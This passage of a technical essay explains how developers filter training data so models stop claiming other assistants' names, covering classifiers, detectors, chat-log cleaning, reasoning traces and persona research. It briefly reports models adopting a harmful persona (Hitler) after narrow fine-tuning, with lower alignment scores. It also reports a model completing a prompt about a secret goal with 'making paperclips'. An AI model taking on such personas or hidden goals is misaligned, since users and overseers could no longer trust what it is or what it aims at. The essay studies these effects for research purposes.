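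Filtering lowered the model's scores on the unwanted biology and barely changed its scores on general benchmarks. On two kinds of biology test questions, where guessing gives 25 percent, the model averaged 39.7 percent without filtering, 29.9 with the blocklist alone and 30.5 with the two-stage filter. Its average scores on general benchmarks were 56.1, 55.5 and 57.4 percent, respectively. The full two-stage process used 0.83 percent as much computation as training the model, and about two-thirds of that was for having language models label and write examples for the classifier.

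The same structure would suit assistant text, but the word list would need more care. "Sarbecovirus" hardly ever appears outside virology, whereas "ChatGPT" appears on many pages that people wrote about it and would probably fail the team's 40 percent test. First-person patterns and stock disclaimers are better candidates for the first stage, with the classifier then determining whether the text actually came from an assistant.

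### When targets are rare

Even an accurate filter produces many false alarms when its targets are rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose 5 million documents in a corpus of 10 billion contain text that a developer wants to remove. Suppose also that the filter catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest.

- The filter removes 0.9 × 5 million = 4.5 million targets.
- It also removes 0.001 × 9.995 billion, or about 10 million, innocent pages.
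- It leaves 500,000 targets in the corpus.

Precision is therefore 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 10), or 31 percent. More than two-thirds of the removed pages should have been kept, even though the filter correctly keeps about 99.9 percent of such pages.

A second stage can fix most of this. If it reads the 14.5 million flagged pages, confirms 90 percent of the real targets and clears 95 percent of the non-targets, the two stages together remove about 4.05 million targets and 500,000 non-targets, which raises precision to 89 percent. At the BERT speed above, the second stage would take less than two days on one machine. But the number of targets left in the corpus almost doubles, to 950,000, because any stage that can clear pages will sometimes clear real targets. The 95 percent figure is also optimistic, since the pages the first filter wrongly flagged are likely to be harder to classify.

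For preventing borrowed identities, high recall seems worth the false alarms. Losing ten million pages would shrink this corpus by 0.1 percent, and developers discard far more than that for other reasons. The heuristic steps for *Olmo 3* reduced 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion. False alarms would be most common among news about chatbots and tutorials on using them, but a model can probably do without a fraction of those pages.

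Even if the filter has high recall but misses all names equally often, the remaining 500,000 targets contain those names in the same proportions as before and still don't include the new assistant's name.

### Detectors of AI-written text

General detectors look for any AI-written text, whether or not it names an assistant. Recent ones make very few mistakes on clean samples. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human texts from a benchmark and 200 texts from recent AI models. Both classified all 400 correctly.

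That is a good result for someone checking individual articles, but the test is too small to show how the method would perform on a web corpus. After zero errors in 200 trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence range), which would mean about 150 million false alarms in a corpus of 10 billion pages.

The error rate also depends on what a user counts as a positive result. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran the same two detectors on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labelled an essay as AI-written. When the researchers also counted "mixed" and lower-confidence labels, GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold.

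Web pages are harder for detectors to classify than essays. Visokay and colleagues set the free Pangram model to flag only 1 percent of human-written English benchmark texts, but it wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of old English-only web pages. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates. The commercial Pangram 4 made almost no such errors, but its maker charges by the word, so the team could afford to use it only on samples.

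Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false positives but misses more AI-written text. On 1.77 million old pages with English text, the free Pangram model and Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to language models, agreed in flagging only 5,278, or 0.3 percent. Their errors on human text were practically independent. On a benchmark of AI-written English, each detector caught about 72 percent of the texts by itself. Given how much their misses overlapped, they would both catch about 58 percent. The free Pangram model caught only 36 percent of AI-written text in other languages.

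Detectors are also poorly suited to the passages that matter most. The free Pangram model needs at least 50 words, and it gives a thread of comments a single score. If one user pastes "I'm Claude, made by Anthropic" into a long human discussion, the page will probably pass the filter. A phrase rule would find that sentence with a tiny fraction of the compute.

Some detectors may work partly by recognizing such phrases. *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper* warns that detectors trained on uncleaned benchmarks can learn to rely on simple surface features. Such a detector would do well on pasted chats but worse on polished articles.

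### What to do with a hit

After a filter flags a page, the developer can discard it or still get some use from it. The table shows five options for an invented page that reads "I'm ChatGPT, made by OpenAI. Bleed the radiators first."

| Action | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| Drop the page | Nothing |
| Cut the passage | "Bleed the radiators first." |
| Exclude the passage from the loss | The whole text as context, with a penalty only for mispredicting "Bleed the radiators first." |
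| Replace the name | "I'm an AI assistant. Bleed the radiators first." |
| Tag the page | "The following text is by a chatbot. I'm ChatGPT, made by OpenAI. Bleed the radiators first." |

Dropping the whole page is the simplest option and leaves no fragments behind. It makes sense for a shared chat, where nearly everything on the page comes from the assistant, but is wasteful for a thread in which only one of 200 posts quotes a chatbot.

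Cutting keeps the other 199 posts. *UltraX* (2026), a method for cleaning pretraining data, includes instructions that allow only deletions and require all clean text to stay unchanged. Some evidence also suggests that mistaken cuts do little damage. To check for leaked test questions, *DataComp-LM* searched its corpus for questions from two benchmarks and deleted the matching strings from the flagged pages. The search produced many false positives, but a model trained on the edited corpus scored slightly higher on both benchmarks than one trained on the original. With assistant text, however, cutting removes the chatbot's introduction but leaves its other sentences with no sign of who wrote them.

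Excluding a passage from the *loss*, the penalty that drives training, is more precise. The total penalty becomes

loss = −Σ *m*ₜ log P(token *t* | earlier tokens)

where *m*ₜ is 0 for tokens in the flagged passage and 1 for all others. The model still reads "I'm ChatGPT" when it predicts what follows, but it gets no reward for producing those words itself. Rho-1, a method that *DataComp-LM* describes, does this for tokens that seem to be of low quality. The developer has to store a mask alongside the text and change the training code. The mask must also cover the whole statement. If it covers only "ChatGPT", the model still learns to write "I'm" in that position and gets no guidance on what comes next.

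Replacing the name keeps the text fluent, but it introduces errors into pages that were flagged by mistake. In the arithmetic example, the first filter flags about 10 million harmless pages and 4.5 million real targets, so automatic replacement would falsify more than twice as many pages as it would fix. News reports would misquote ChatGPT, and the piano teacher would be described as an AI assistant. Even on a real target, the developer has to find and replace the maker, the version number and every later mention of either. A neutral placeholder avoids false statements but teaches the model to write placeholders. The cleaning instructions in *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026) forbid marks such as "[REDACTED]" and require deletion without a trace.

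Tagging keeps all the information, and a wrong tag does little harm. The tag must be in the text itself, because the model isn't trained on the page's metadata. If the model learns that "I am ChatGPT" follows such tags, it might produce that introduction less often where there is no tag. This depends on high recall, because each missed page is an example of the introduction without a tag. It could also fail once fine-tuning begins, because the chat format indicates just as clearly as a tag that a chatbot is speaking.

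Nobody seems to have compared these five options by counting false identity claims afterwards. Until someone does, the safest combination looks like dropping pages that are mostly chat and cutting or masking passages in the rest.

### Whether ordinary quality filters do the job

Published web pipelines document many filters, but apparently none for identity. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes the web data behind the Falcon models, one of which later named OpenAI as its maker. The RefinedWeb steps include an address blocklist, language identification, repetition rules, the removal of navigation lines and deduplication. The web steps in *Dolma* (2024), FineWeb, *Nemotron-CC* (2024) and Olmo 3 are broadly similar, with added quality rules and classifiers. None of the listed steps targets self-introductions or AI boilerplate. DCLM's date cutoff comes closest. Companies with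 closed models rarely publish their pipelines, so some may well run an identity filter.

Without a filter for this purpose, any protection has to come from filters built for other purposes. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how well such filters stop machine-generated pages, using output from tools that website owners use against AI crawlers. Poison Fountain returns fluent text and code with deliberate errors, while "tarpits" such as Nepenthes trap crawlers in endless generated pages. The researchers ran the output through reproductions of four public pipelines and compared it with real text and code.

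| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages (trained on web text) | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

The percentages are the shares that survived. Under FineWeb and C4, the poisoned text survived more often than the average crawled page, mostly because only 28.1 percent of the crawled pages were in English and these pipelines discard the rest. Among the English crawled pages, about 31 percent survived FineWeb and 54 percent survived C4, so the filters removed somewhat more of the poisoned text than of ordinary English text.

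They did so for unrelated reasons. Most of the losses came from a rule that requires most words to contain a letter. That rule removed real technical documentation at an even higher rate. In contrast, the fourth pipeline, StarCoder2, passed 93.6 percent of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0 percent of ordinary code from GitHub.

Formatting alone could determine whether a page passed the filters. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the page layout of one homemade tarpit and filled it with random but locally plausible text. With normal punctuation, 91.9 percent of the pages passed the FineWeb pipeline, compared with 16.4 percent when paragraphs had no punctuation at the end. The team also searched more than 443 million documents from two crawls in the released FineWeb dataset and found one Nepenthes page.

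These tools don't produce ordinary chatbot answers, so the survival rates don't carry over directly, but chatbot answers probably pass the filters for the same reason. A typical chatbot answer has complete sentences, clean punctuation and little repetition, all of which help text pass the rules. Filters that select for predictable text may even favor chatbot answers. Zhang and colleagues found that Poison Fountain's text was more predictable, by the measure they used, than FineWeb's human and other web text.

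The DCLM quality classifier raises a more specific concern because its developers trained it partly on chatbot-style examples. *DataComp-LM* describes it as a fastText model trained on 200,000 "high-quality" documents and 200,000 random web documents. Of the "high-quality" documents, 100,000 came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic set of instructions and answers for training general-purpose assistants (*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, 2026). The rest were questions and top-rated answers from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. The classifier scores each page by its resemblance to this mixture, and the pipeline keeps the top 10 percent.

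The choice paid off on benchmarks, with a gain of 3.5 points over more conventional examples such as Wikipedia and books. The likely side effect is a preference for text that looks like an assistant's answer. Several findings point that way:

- *Gaperon* (2025) hid 35 benchmark documents in a large web corpus. The DCLM classifier ranked them higher and more consistently than the other classifiers did.
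- *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) trained a classifier on the same mixture and found that it gave some well-written pages a near-zero score. The researchers suspect that it had learned to treat news articles and other text outside the question-and-answer format as low quality.
- When Zhang and colleagues applied the DCLM classifier by itself, 42.6 percent of Poison Fountain's text scored above the threshold, against 11.2 percent of real English pages.

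None of these studies tested real chat logs, so it can only be inferred, though fairly strongly, that the filters keep assistant text at a higher rate than other text. If 42.6 percent of chat logs passed and 11.2 percent of other pages did, the chat logs' share of the corpus would almost quadruple. A filter might reject a news report that quotes ChatGPT but keep the chat itself.

DCLM's date cutoff kept nearly all ChatGPT text out of its corpus, so its classifier had little of it to select. A developer who applies the classifier to newer crawls loses that protection. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines DCLM's classifier with a second fastText classifier, whose "high-quality" examples include more synthetic text. A developer adding an identity filter to such a pipeline should examine both the pages the quality classifier keeps and a random sample of the crawl, because the two may contain very different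 amounts of assistant text.

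## Filtering chat logs and instruction data

Filters for web text don't cover fine-tuning data. Much of this data is *chat logs*, which are records of real conversations with an assistant, and *instruction data*, which pairs requests with good answers.

Chat logs and instruction datasets are small compared with the web. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a fine-tuning mix of 939,344 prompts, which the Allen Institute for AI used to turn Meta's Llama 3.1 base models into assistants. About 100,000 of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations, from which the team chose conversations that GPT-4 had answered.

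Such sets are small but dense in statements about the assistant, as Šekrst's counts for OLMo 2 showed. Users greet a chatbot, ask what it is and test what it will refuse, all of which invite it to talk about itself. In *Some models don't identify with their official name*, an earlier survey of 102 models, Kimi K2.5 introduced itself as Claude even in reply to "hi".

This material now also reaches models before fine-tuning. In the 100 billion tokens of Olmo 3's midtraining mix, instruction data accounts for about 6.1 billion and examples of step-by-step reasoning for about 8.3 billion. The Olmo 3 team tested an intermediate mix with and without both kinds. Including them raised the average benchmark score from 48.8 to 50.7 and the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7, and no category got worse. This gives developers good reason to keep the data in midtraining, but if they filter only before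 fine-tuning, the model will already have trained on the unfiltered text.

Preparing chat data for training can also remove the markers that show who is speaking. When the Olmo 3 team left these markers in the midtraining data, the model began to produce them in its answers, and its score on one mathematics test fell from 49 to 0, mainly because the grading software could no longer read the answers. The team removed the markers and separated messages with blank lines. A filter that needs to know who is speaking should therefore run before the markers are removed.

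Discarded examples can also re-enter the training data. For midtraining, the team used an expanded version of the Tülu 3 data that included examples left out of the final release. Some of these may have been replies that Lambert and colleagues had removed for naming OpenAI. If so, the new mix restored those replies, unless a later step removed them again.

### Deleting replies

The simplest procedure is to delete any reply that looks like another assistant's. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a project that had to do this soon after ChatGPT's release. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote messages for the dataset, playing both the user and the assistant, and some pasted in ChatGPT's answers, which the project's rules forbade. The organizers banned people they caught and deleted their contributions. They also searched for telltale strings, such as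 "as a large language model" and "knowledge cutoff after September 2021", and removed the messages that contained them.

Kilcher and colleagues acknowledged that these measures could not remove all of ChatGPT's text. The phrase search probably also flagged some text that volunteers wrote themselves. Under the same rules, volunteers were supposed to warn users about risky topics by explaining that the assistant, as a language model, could be wrong, so a conscientious volunteer might have written almost exactly the words that the filter deleted.

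Deleting one message from a conversation can also require deleting others. OpenAssistant stored its conversations as trees, in which each message could have several replies. Deleting a message meant deleting every message below it, however good, because a reply makes little sense without the message it answers. Filtering out an introduction can therefore remove a whole conversation if it appears in the assistant's first turn, but only a single message if it appears in the last.

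Other developers started from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. The developers of Vicuna, an early open chatbot, trained on it first but never released their exact dataset, so later projects mostly used a community copy labelled "unfiltered". Despite the label, its compilers had used phrase lists to remove refusals and moralizing, and "unfiltered" referred to the less restricted chatbot they hoped to train. Such a list catches "As an AI language model, I can't help with that" but misses "I'm ChatGPT, nice to meet you!" unless someone has also added the name.

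Lambert and colleagues excluded ShareGPT for a different reason. Its users had never agreed to let anyone train on their conversations. From the data they did use, they removed items containing keywords such as "OpenAI", as well as existing replies that gave information about models or their developers. The second rule is broader than a search for self-introductions, since it covers a sentence like "GPT-4 has a larger context window than its predecessor", in which the assistant says nothing about itself.

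A keyword rule applied to instruction data can discard a Python exercise that uses OpenAI's software library, or a user's request for help with a job application to OpenAI. Chat logs, unlike most web pages, label each speaker, so a developer can search only the assistant's turns and avoid discarding a conversation just because the user mentioned OpenAI.

But that restriction creates a new gap. Suppose a user asks "Are you ChatGPT?" and the assistant answers "Yes, I am." The name is in the user's message and the false claim is in the assistant's, so a search of either message alone misses the combination. If the conversation stays in the training data, the new model learns to say yes. A better rule would first find users' questions about the assistant's identity, then examine the answers whether or not they contain a name.

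Discarding chat logs altogether would avoid these problems, but it would also make the model somewhat worse. When Lambert and colleagues removed WildChat from the data for their 8-billion-parameter model, its average score fell from 60.1 to 58.9, and its score on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of chat quality, fell from 12.4 to 7.5. The model evidently learns something from real conversations that it doesn't learn from the rest of the mix, so they are worth filtering reply by reply.

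### Rewriting replies

When many replies contain identity-related content, rewriting them saves data that deletion would waste. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025), a study of how fine-tuning affects safety, found such content in about 15 percent of several hundred answers from a dataset written with GPT-4. The researchers searched for it with a list of patterns, confirmed each match by hand, and rewrote the answers to remove it while keeping their meaning and structure.

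The 15 percent does not measure how often assistants introduce themselves. The researchers' examples are "an AI", "a language model" and "my knowledge update", none of which names a company.

Their answers also show why cutting only the identity phrase can fail. GPT-4 usually followed the phrase with a refusal and then a more general answer. An invented reply might read, "As a language model, I can't taste soup. I'm sorry, but I'm not able to judge yours. Most soups improve with a little acid." If an editor cuts only the first sentence, a model trained on the rest learns to apologize for no reason. The editor has to remove the apology too and keep the advice about acid. This was easier for the researchers because they worked on a version of the dataset they had already reduced to simple sentences.

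Hand editing doesn't scale well. If 15 percent of the 939,344 replies in a mix the size of Tülu 3's needed editing, an editor who spent one minute on each would take about 2,350 hours. A language model could do the work faster, but it is also an assistant with a name, so somebody would have to check its output for signs of its own identity.

### Replacing the name

A faster kind of rewriting swaps the other assistant's name for that of the developer's assistant. Suppose Tallow Labs is training an assistant named Wren on chat logs that contain the phrase "Claude, made by Anthropic". If the company replaces only that exact phrase, Wren may give its own name and then describe Anthropic's history as its maker's. To avoid this, the company replaces every "Claude" with "Wren" and every "Anthropic" with "Tallow Labs". The table applies this rule to six invented sentences.

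| Original | After replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm Claude, made by Anthropic." | "I'm Wren, made by Tallow Labs." | True |
| "Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021." | "Former OpenAI employees founded Tallow Labs in 2021." | False company history |
| "Anthropic also offers Haiku and Opus." | "Tallow Labs also offers Haiku and Opus." | False, and the product names still point to Claude |
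| "Anthropic trained me with a written constitution." | "Tallow Labs trained me with a written constitution." | False unless it did so |
| "My training data ends in April 2024." | Unchanged | False unless the dates happen to match |
| "Claude Monet painted water lilies at Giverny." | "Wren Monet painted water lilies at Giverny." | False |

Only the first sentence is reliably true afterward. The second is arguably worse than before, because the rule has turned a correct statement about Anthropic into a false one about Tallow Labs, which no filter for rival names will find. The fifth contains no name, so the rule doesn't change it. A rule that looks for "Claude" in Latin letters also misses Russian and Chinese transliterations.

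Replacing another assistant's name with Wren's is not enough for questions about identity. If a user asked "Are you Claude?" and the assistant agreed, replacing the name throughout makes the exchange correct for Wren but removes an example of a user suggesting a rival's name. Replacing it only in the assistant's turns may produce "Yes, I'm Wren" in answer to "Are you Claude?" Name replacement cannot produce the answer Wren needs to learn, which is "No, I'm Wren."

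Replacement does have one advantage over deletion. In the earlier example of 1,000 self-introductions, it would raise the new assistant's share from zero to 100 percent. A developer can get the same benefit more safely by deleting the old introductions and writing new ones, as the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 teams did with small sets of identity prompts.

### Names in reasoning traces

Many current models write a *reasoning trace*, in which they work through a request before giving the final answer. Their training data includes these traces, and another assistant's name can remain in a trace after someone has removed it from the answer. For instance, a trace might read, "The user wants to know who I am. I'm Qwen, from Alibaba, so I'll introduce myself briefly." If the answer that follows is just "I'm an AI assistant", a filter that checks only answers will keep the example in the data.

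The trace affects the answer because the model generates it first and then treats it as context. With invented numbers, suppose the trained model calls itself Qwen in 10 percent of its traces. When it does, it repeats the name in half of its answers. When it doesn't, it gives that name in 0.5 percent of them. The share of answers with the wrong name is then

(0.10 × 0.5) + (0.90 × 0.005) = 0.0545, or about 5.5 percent.

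If cleaner traces reduce the 10 percent to 1 percent, the total falls to about 1 percent, even though the model treats each kind of trace as before.

In the 102-model survey, DeepSeek V3 identified itself as ChatGPT, and its trace included the words "As ChatGPT, I should respond accordingly." The survey counted wrong names in both traces and answers, so its totals include cases that a user who saw only the answer might have missed.

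Traces are also much longer than answers. The fine-tuning data for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 came to 45.4 billion tokens for the reasoning version, Think, and 3.4 billion for Instruct, which answers directly. A filter that examined only final answers would probably leave most of the Think data unchecked.

The Olmo 3 team had particular reason to check its reasoning traces, because other companies' models had written them. Alibaba's QwQ-32B generated most of the traces for mathematics and code, and DeepSeek R1 generated those for general chat and safety. The team removed examples that mentioned other model developers or training cutoff dates. In the team's experience, keeping a model's identity intact after this much distillation takes considerable work on the data and system prompt.

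When a trace contains a name, dropping the whole example is usually best. Later steps can depend on earlier ones, so cutting only a sentence may leave a gap in the reasoning, and the model would learn to leave similar gaps.

### Data ordered from another model

Tülu 3's fine-tuning mix included text distilled from two competing models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o write about 220,000 mathematics problems with solutions, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Python programs for about 35,000 coding problems. They also had GPT-4o write new replies where the existing ones came from weaker models.

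Because the developer controls the request, it can prevent the other model from generating some false names. A system prompt that begins "You are Wren, made by Tallow Labs" should make that model use the right name. Lehr and colleagues changed the identity that GPT-4o adopted by adding a single line. This approach works less well for traces, since a model may mention the instruction, as in "The system prompt wants me to be called Wren." If the developer then trains on those traces without that system prompt, Wren learns to refer to instructions that aren't there.

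The list of names to search for has to cover every well-known assistant, whichever model wrote the text. In the 102-model survey, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in reply to one Chinese prompt and DeepSeek in reply to another. A developer who generated Chinese conversations with Claude and searched them only for "Claude" would miss both mistakes.

After fine-tuning, many developers order a further kind of data, *preference pairs*. Each pair contains two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the model favor the better one. The method that worked best for Lambert and colleagues, a form of direct preference optimization that the Olmo 3 team also used, increases the quantity

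margin = (1/|*c*|) log[π(*c*)/π₀(*c*)] − (1/|*r*|) log[π(*r*)/π₀(*r*)]

Here *c* is the chosen answer, *r* is the rejected answer, |*c*| and |*r*| are their lengths in tokens, π is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before this stage.

The effect of a wrong name depends on which answer contains it. Suppose the chosen answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one 50.

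- If only the chosen answer begins "I'm ChatGPT", that opening enters the margin with a weight of 1/200, or +0.005, and becomes more likely.
- If only the rejected answer begins that way, the weight is −1/50, or −0.02, and the opening becomes less likely.
- If both do, the weights add up to −0.015, so the opening still becomes less likely. The sign would reverse if the chosen answer were the shorter of the two.

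The Olmo 3 team applied their identity filter to the chosen answers in their preference data but not to the rejected ones, reasoning that a bad rejected answer can provide a useful contrast. A name like "ChatGPT" left in a rejected answer does little harm and may help steer the model away from using it, but it doesn't teach the model which name to use instead.

### The two sizes of Olmo 3

None of these teams tested their filters by training a model with and without the filter and publishing how often each version made false identity claims. The closest equivalent is Olmo 3 Think, whose two sizes were trained on differently filtered data. Before fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter model, the team removed responses in which the assistant had an identity other than Olmo, along with irrelevant prompts such as requests to generate a photo. The team had trained the 7-billion-parameter model without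 this extra filtering.

The 7B data had still passed the first filter, for other developers' names and cutoff dates. Its counts for several sources, including OpenAssistant, match the published totals after that filter. The data for the two sizes therefore differs in whether a second, more specific filter followed. The table compares prompt counts for some of the sources and for the whole mix.

| Source | 7B mix | 32B mix | Removed |
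|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 83,054 | 76,209 | 8.2% |
| CoCoNot (requests a model should not simply fulfill) | 10,227 | 9,549 | 6.6% |
| WildGuardMix (safety) | 38,315 | 36,673 | 4.3% |
| WildJailbreak (safety) | 41,100 | 40,002 | 2.7% |
| OpenAssistant (volunteers' prompts) | 6,800 | 6,647 | 2.3% |
| Aya (many languages) | 98,597 | 97,156 | 1.5% |
| Mathematics, science and code | 1,626,189 | 1,626,165 | 0.001% |
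| Whole mix | 2,268,468 | 2,253,916 | 0.6% |

The second step removed 14,552 examples, and only 24 of them came from the mathematics, science and code sets, which make up over 70 percent of the mix. This suggests that a developer with limited time for manual checks should focus on the chat and safety data. Because the total is low, the developer can delete the flagged examples without losing much data, which would not be true of a dataset where 15 percent of the answers need work.

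The counts don't show how many of the 14,552 examples contained a wrong identity. Real users often ask chatbots for pictures, so image requests may account for much of the loss from WildChat. CoCoNot could have lost examples for either reason, since it includes both requests that a model cannot carry out and requests that treat the model as a person. Still, some wrong identities must have got through the first filter, or the team would have had little reason to add a second. The table also includes OpenAssistant prompts, but DeepSeek R1 had written new answers to them, so their losses aren't evidence of what Kilcher and colleagues missed in 2023.

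The team also reduced the amount of irrelevant material in WildChat, including an excess of basic greetings. In informal tests, they found that the model behaved better afterwards, but they did not report false identity claims separately. Assistants often introduce themselves when greeted, so removing greetings probably also removed some self-introductions.

No published figure shows whether the second filter helped. The survey of 190 models groups OLMo's Instruct variants together and reports that when they gave a wrong name, it was almost always ChatGPT. It doesn't give separate false-claim rates for the 7B and 32B models, and the counts above describe the data for Think rather than Instruct.

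Even with such figures, a lower rate at 32B would be weak evidence for the filter, because the two models differ in much else:

- The 32B model has more than four times as many parameters, and a larger model may learn its own name from fewer examples.
- Its midtrained version combines two separate training runs, while the 7B version comes from one.
- It trained on 100 billion tokens in the stage that teaches a model to handle long texts, against 50 billion for the 7B.
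- It then learned from 200,000 preference pairs instead of 150,000, and the original 32B release had 750 steps of reinforcement learning where the 7B had 1,400.

A cleaner test would fine-tune the 7B model twice from the same starting point, once with the 14,552 examples and once without them, and ask both versions several thousand times who they are. Both mixes also contain 290 prompts that teach the model the name Olmo, which might hide any benefit from the filter. Repeating both runs without those prompts would show the filter's effect on its own.

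## What remains after the names are removed

Even if a developer's filters removed "I am ChatGPT" and every other self-introduction from the training text, a model could still adopt another assistant's identity. It could infer that identity from the many articles about what ChatGPT and Claude are like and who makes them. It could also imitate chat replies, which keep a recognizable manner after the names are removed. A model that picks up Claude's manner this way may then give Claude's name as well.

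### The persona-selection account

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes an account of how a model acquires a character. In pretraining, the model learns to continue text by many kinds of speakers, including real people, fictional characters and existing AI systems. Fine-tuning then selects and refines one character, which the paper calls the Assistant. Each training example counts as evidence about who the Assistant is, raising the probability of characters who would likely have given that answer and lowering the probability of the others. In the paper's formal statement, the result is a probability distribution over characters, so the context can still shift the model from one to another.

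If this account is right, a model can claim a false identity without copying another assistant's introduction. Its fine-tuning examples may be polite, helpful and cautious but never give a name. A famous assistant with the same traits fits those examples well, and the model has already learned its name from news text. This could explain why Falcon answered that OpenAI had built it.

Researchers started a reasoning trace for Claude Opus 4 with an unfinished sentence about a secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips", the standard goal of a rogue AI in stories and thought experiments. Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that fine-tuning had rewarded this goal, so it more likely came from human writing about AI.

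They also cite an experiment with an invented chatbot called Pangolin, described as answering in German. Researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of that description but no examples of Pangolin speaking. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. The variety of wording mattered. In an earlier attempt, reported in *Taken out of context* (2023), the researchers trained GPT-3 on 300 identical copies of each chatbot's description, and it acted on the descriptions in at most 6 percent of tests, compared with 2 percent before training. Web text about ChatGPT is varied, like the paraphrases, because thousands of people have described it in their own words.

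The Pangolin prompts supplied the name, though, and the model only had to produce the behavior. To borrow an identity, a model must do the reverse and infer the name from the behavior. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how complete their account is. Their account explains bizarre answers as failed attempts to portray a character, which makes it hard to refute.

### Harmless facts that add up to an identity

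Research on *weird generalization*, in which training on a narrow subject changes a model's behavior far outside it, comes closer to that reverse step. Betley and colleagues introduced the term in a 2025 paper. In one experiment, they trained a model to use archaic bird names, and it began answering other questions as if the current date were in the 19th century, for example by putting the number of US states at 38. In another, they fine-tuned a model on harmless facts about Adolf Hitler, none of which identified him on its own, and the model took on his persona.

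Berczi, Kim and colleagues followed up on the Hitler experiment in the 2026 paper *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*. They first tried it without any training, by putting a varying number of questions and answers into the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B, such as a birthplace "in Austria near the German border". They then asked five questions about the speaker's identity, 20 times each. With about six facts in the prompt, half of the answers identified the speaker as Hitler. The model's views also changed, and on five unrelated questions, a score for how well its answers fitted a harmless assistant fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100.

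GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on 90 such facts identified itself as Hitler in 71 percent of answers after two passes through the data and in 99 percent after five.

Berczi and colleagues describe the process as a gradual accumulation of evidence. In its simplest form, with independent facts, this is

odds after *k* facts = starting odds × *r*ᵏ

where *r* is how many times likelier each fact is if the speaker is that person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *r* is 3 and the starting odds are 1 to 729. After three facts the odds are 1 to 27, a probability of 3.6 percent. After six they are even, and after nine they are 27 to 1, or 96 percent. The probability stays near zero for a while and then rises steeply, roughly as it did in Llama.

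No single fact in this example reveals the identity, so a filter that checks passages one at a time has little to detect. MATS, the research program that supported Berczi and colleagues, lists a study in which content filters rarely flagged sets of facts like these.

In the prompt experiments, lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names produced essentially no change of persona, even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the facts must point to a coherent character who is well represented in the pretraining data. ChatGPT and Claude presumably qualify, and a model being trained as an AI assistant is already much more like either of them than like a dictator. But none of these experiments used facts about a commercial assistant. Berczi and colleagues also acknowledge that the prompt version is largely role-play, because the models often notice that the user wants them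 to guess a character, so the fine-tuning result is more relevant to borrowed identities.

Putting examples of ordinary assistant answers in the prompt undid 68 percent of the damage to GPT-4.1's alignment score when the model had been fine-tuned for two passes, but only 14 percent when it had been fine-tuned for five.

### From a manner to a name

Removing names from chat logs leaves most of the assistant's style in place. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier trained to recognize which model had written a text. It was still right more than 90 percent of the time on texts that had been rephrased or translated, and it did better than chance even on summaries. Using a model to reword another assistant's replies is therefore unlikely to remove every trace of that assistant.

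Models trained on such replies pick up the style. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026), small models trained on one teacher's outputs reproduced that teacher's typical sequences of word types, such as adjective–noun–verb, more than those of other teachers. This happened on prompts they had not seen in training, even when the researchers ignored leftover formatting marks.

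A model can write like Claude and still give its own name. Its style will lead it to call itself Claude only if it has learned that the two go together. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, tested whether a model can learn such a link from documents alone. They wrote 1,000 documents about an invented character, Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having friends. They trained two models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B, on these documents mixed with ordinary web text. Neither behavior appeared. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 answers in the rubber-duck style that didn't mention friendship, and the models began advising users to let their friendships fade.

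Across three invented characters, the untrained behavior appeared in 23 to 93 percent of answers, and in none without the documents. The links could also form a chain. The team added documents about another character who discourages friendship and recommends whisky. After training in the rubber-duck style alone, Qwen recommended whisky in 64 percent of answers, although no document mentioned both the rubber-duck style and whisky.

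The same could happen with a real assistant. Some articles describe how Claude talks, and others report that Anthropic makes Claude. If a model trains on both kinds and is then fine-tuned on nameless replies written the way Claude talks, it might become more likely to name Anthropic as its maker. A developer could not prevent this by deleting the pages that both describe how Claude talks and name its maker, because the model can connect the two facts from separate pages.

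The strength of this effect in real assistants is uncertain. Commercial assistants resemble one another, so their styles are harder to recognize than Ducky's. When Hahm and colleagues trained Qwen on a similar but different behavior, such as explaining science like a teacher instead of a duck, the linked behavior appeared in no more than 10 percent of answers. Plain politeness may therefore not point to any particular assistant. A developer's own identity data would also compete with the link, which Hahm and colleagues did not test.

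### Seven models under other names

If a model has learned Claude as a character, telling it that it is Claude should change more than the name it gives. In July 2026, researchers tested this on three Chinese models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen3-235B) and four Western ones (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B). They kept each model unchanged, added one system prompt line that assigned it an identity, and compared its answers with those it gave without that line.

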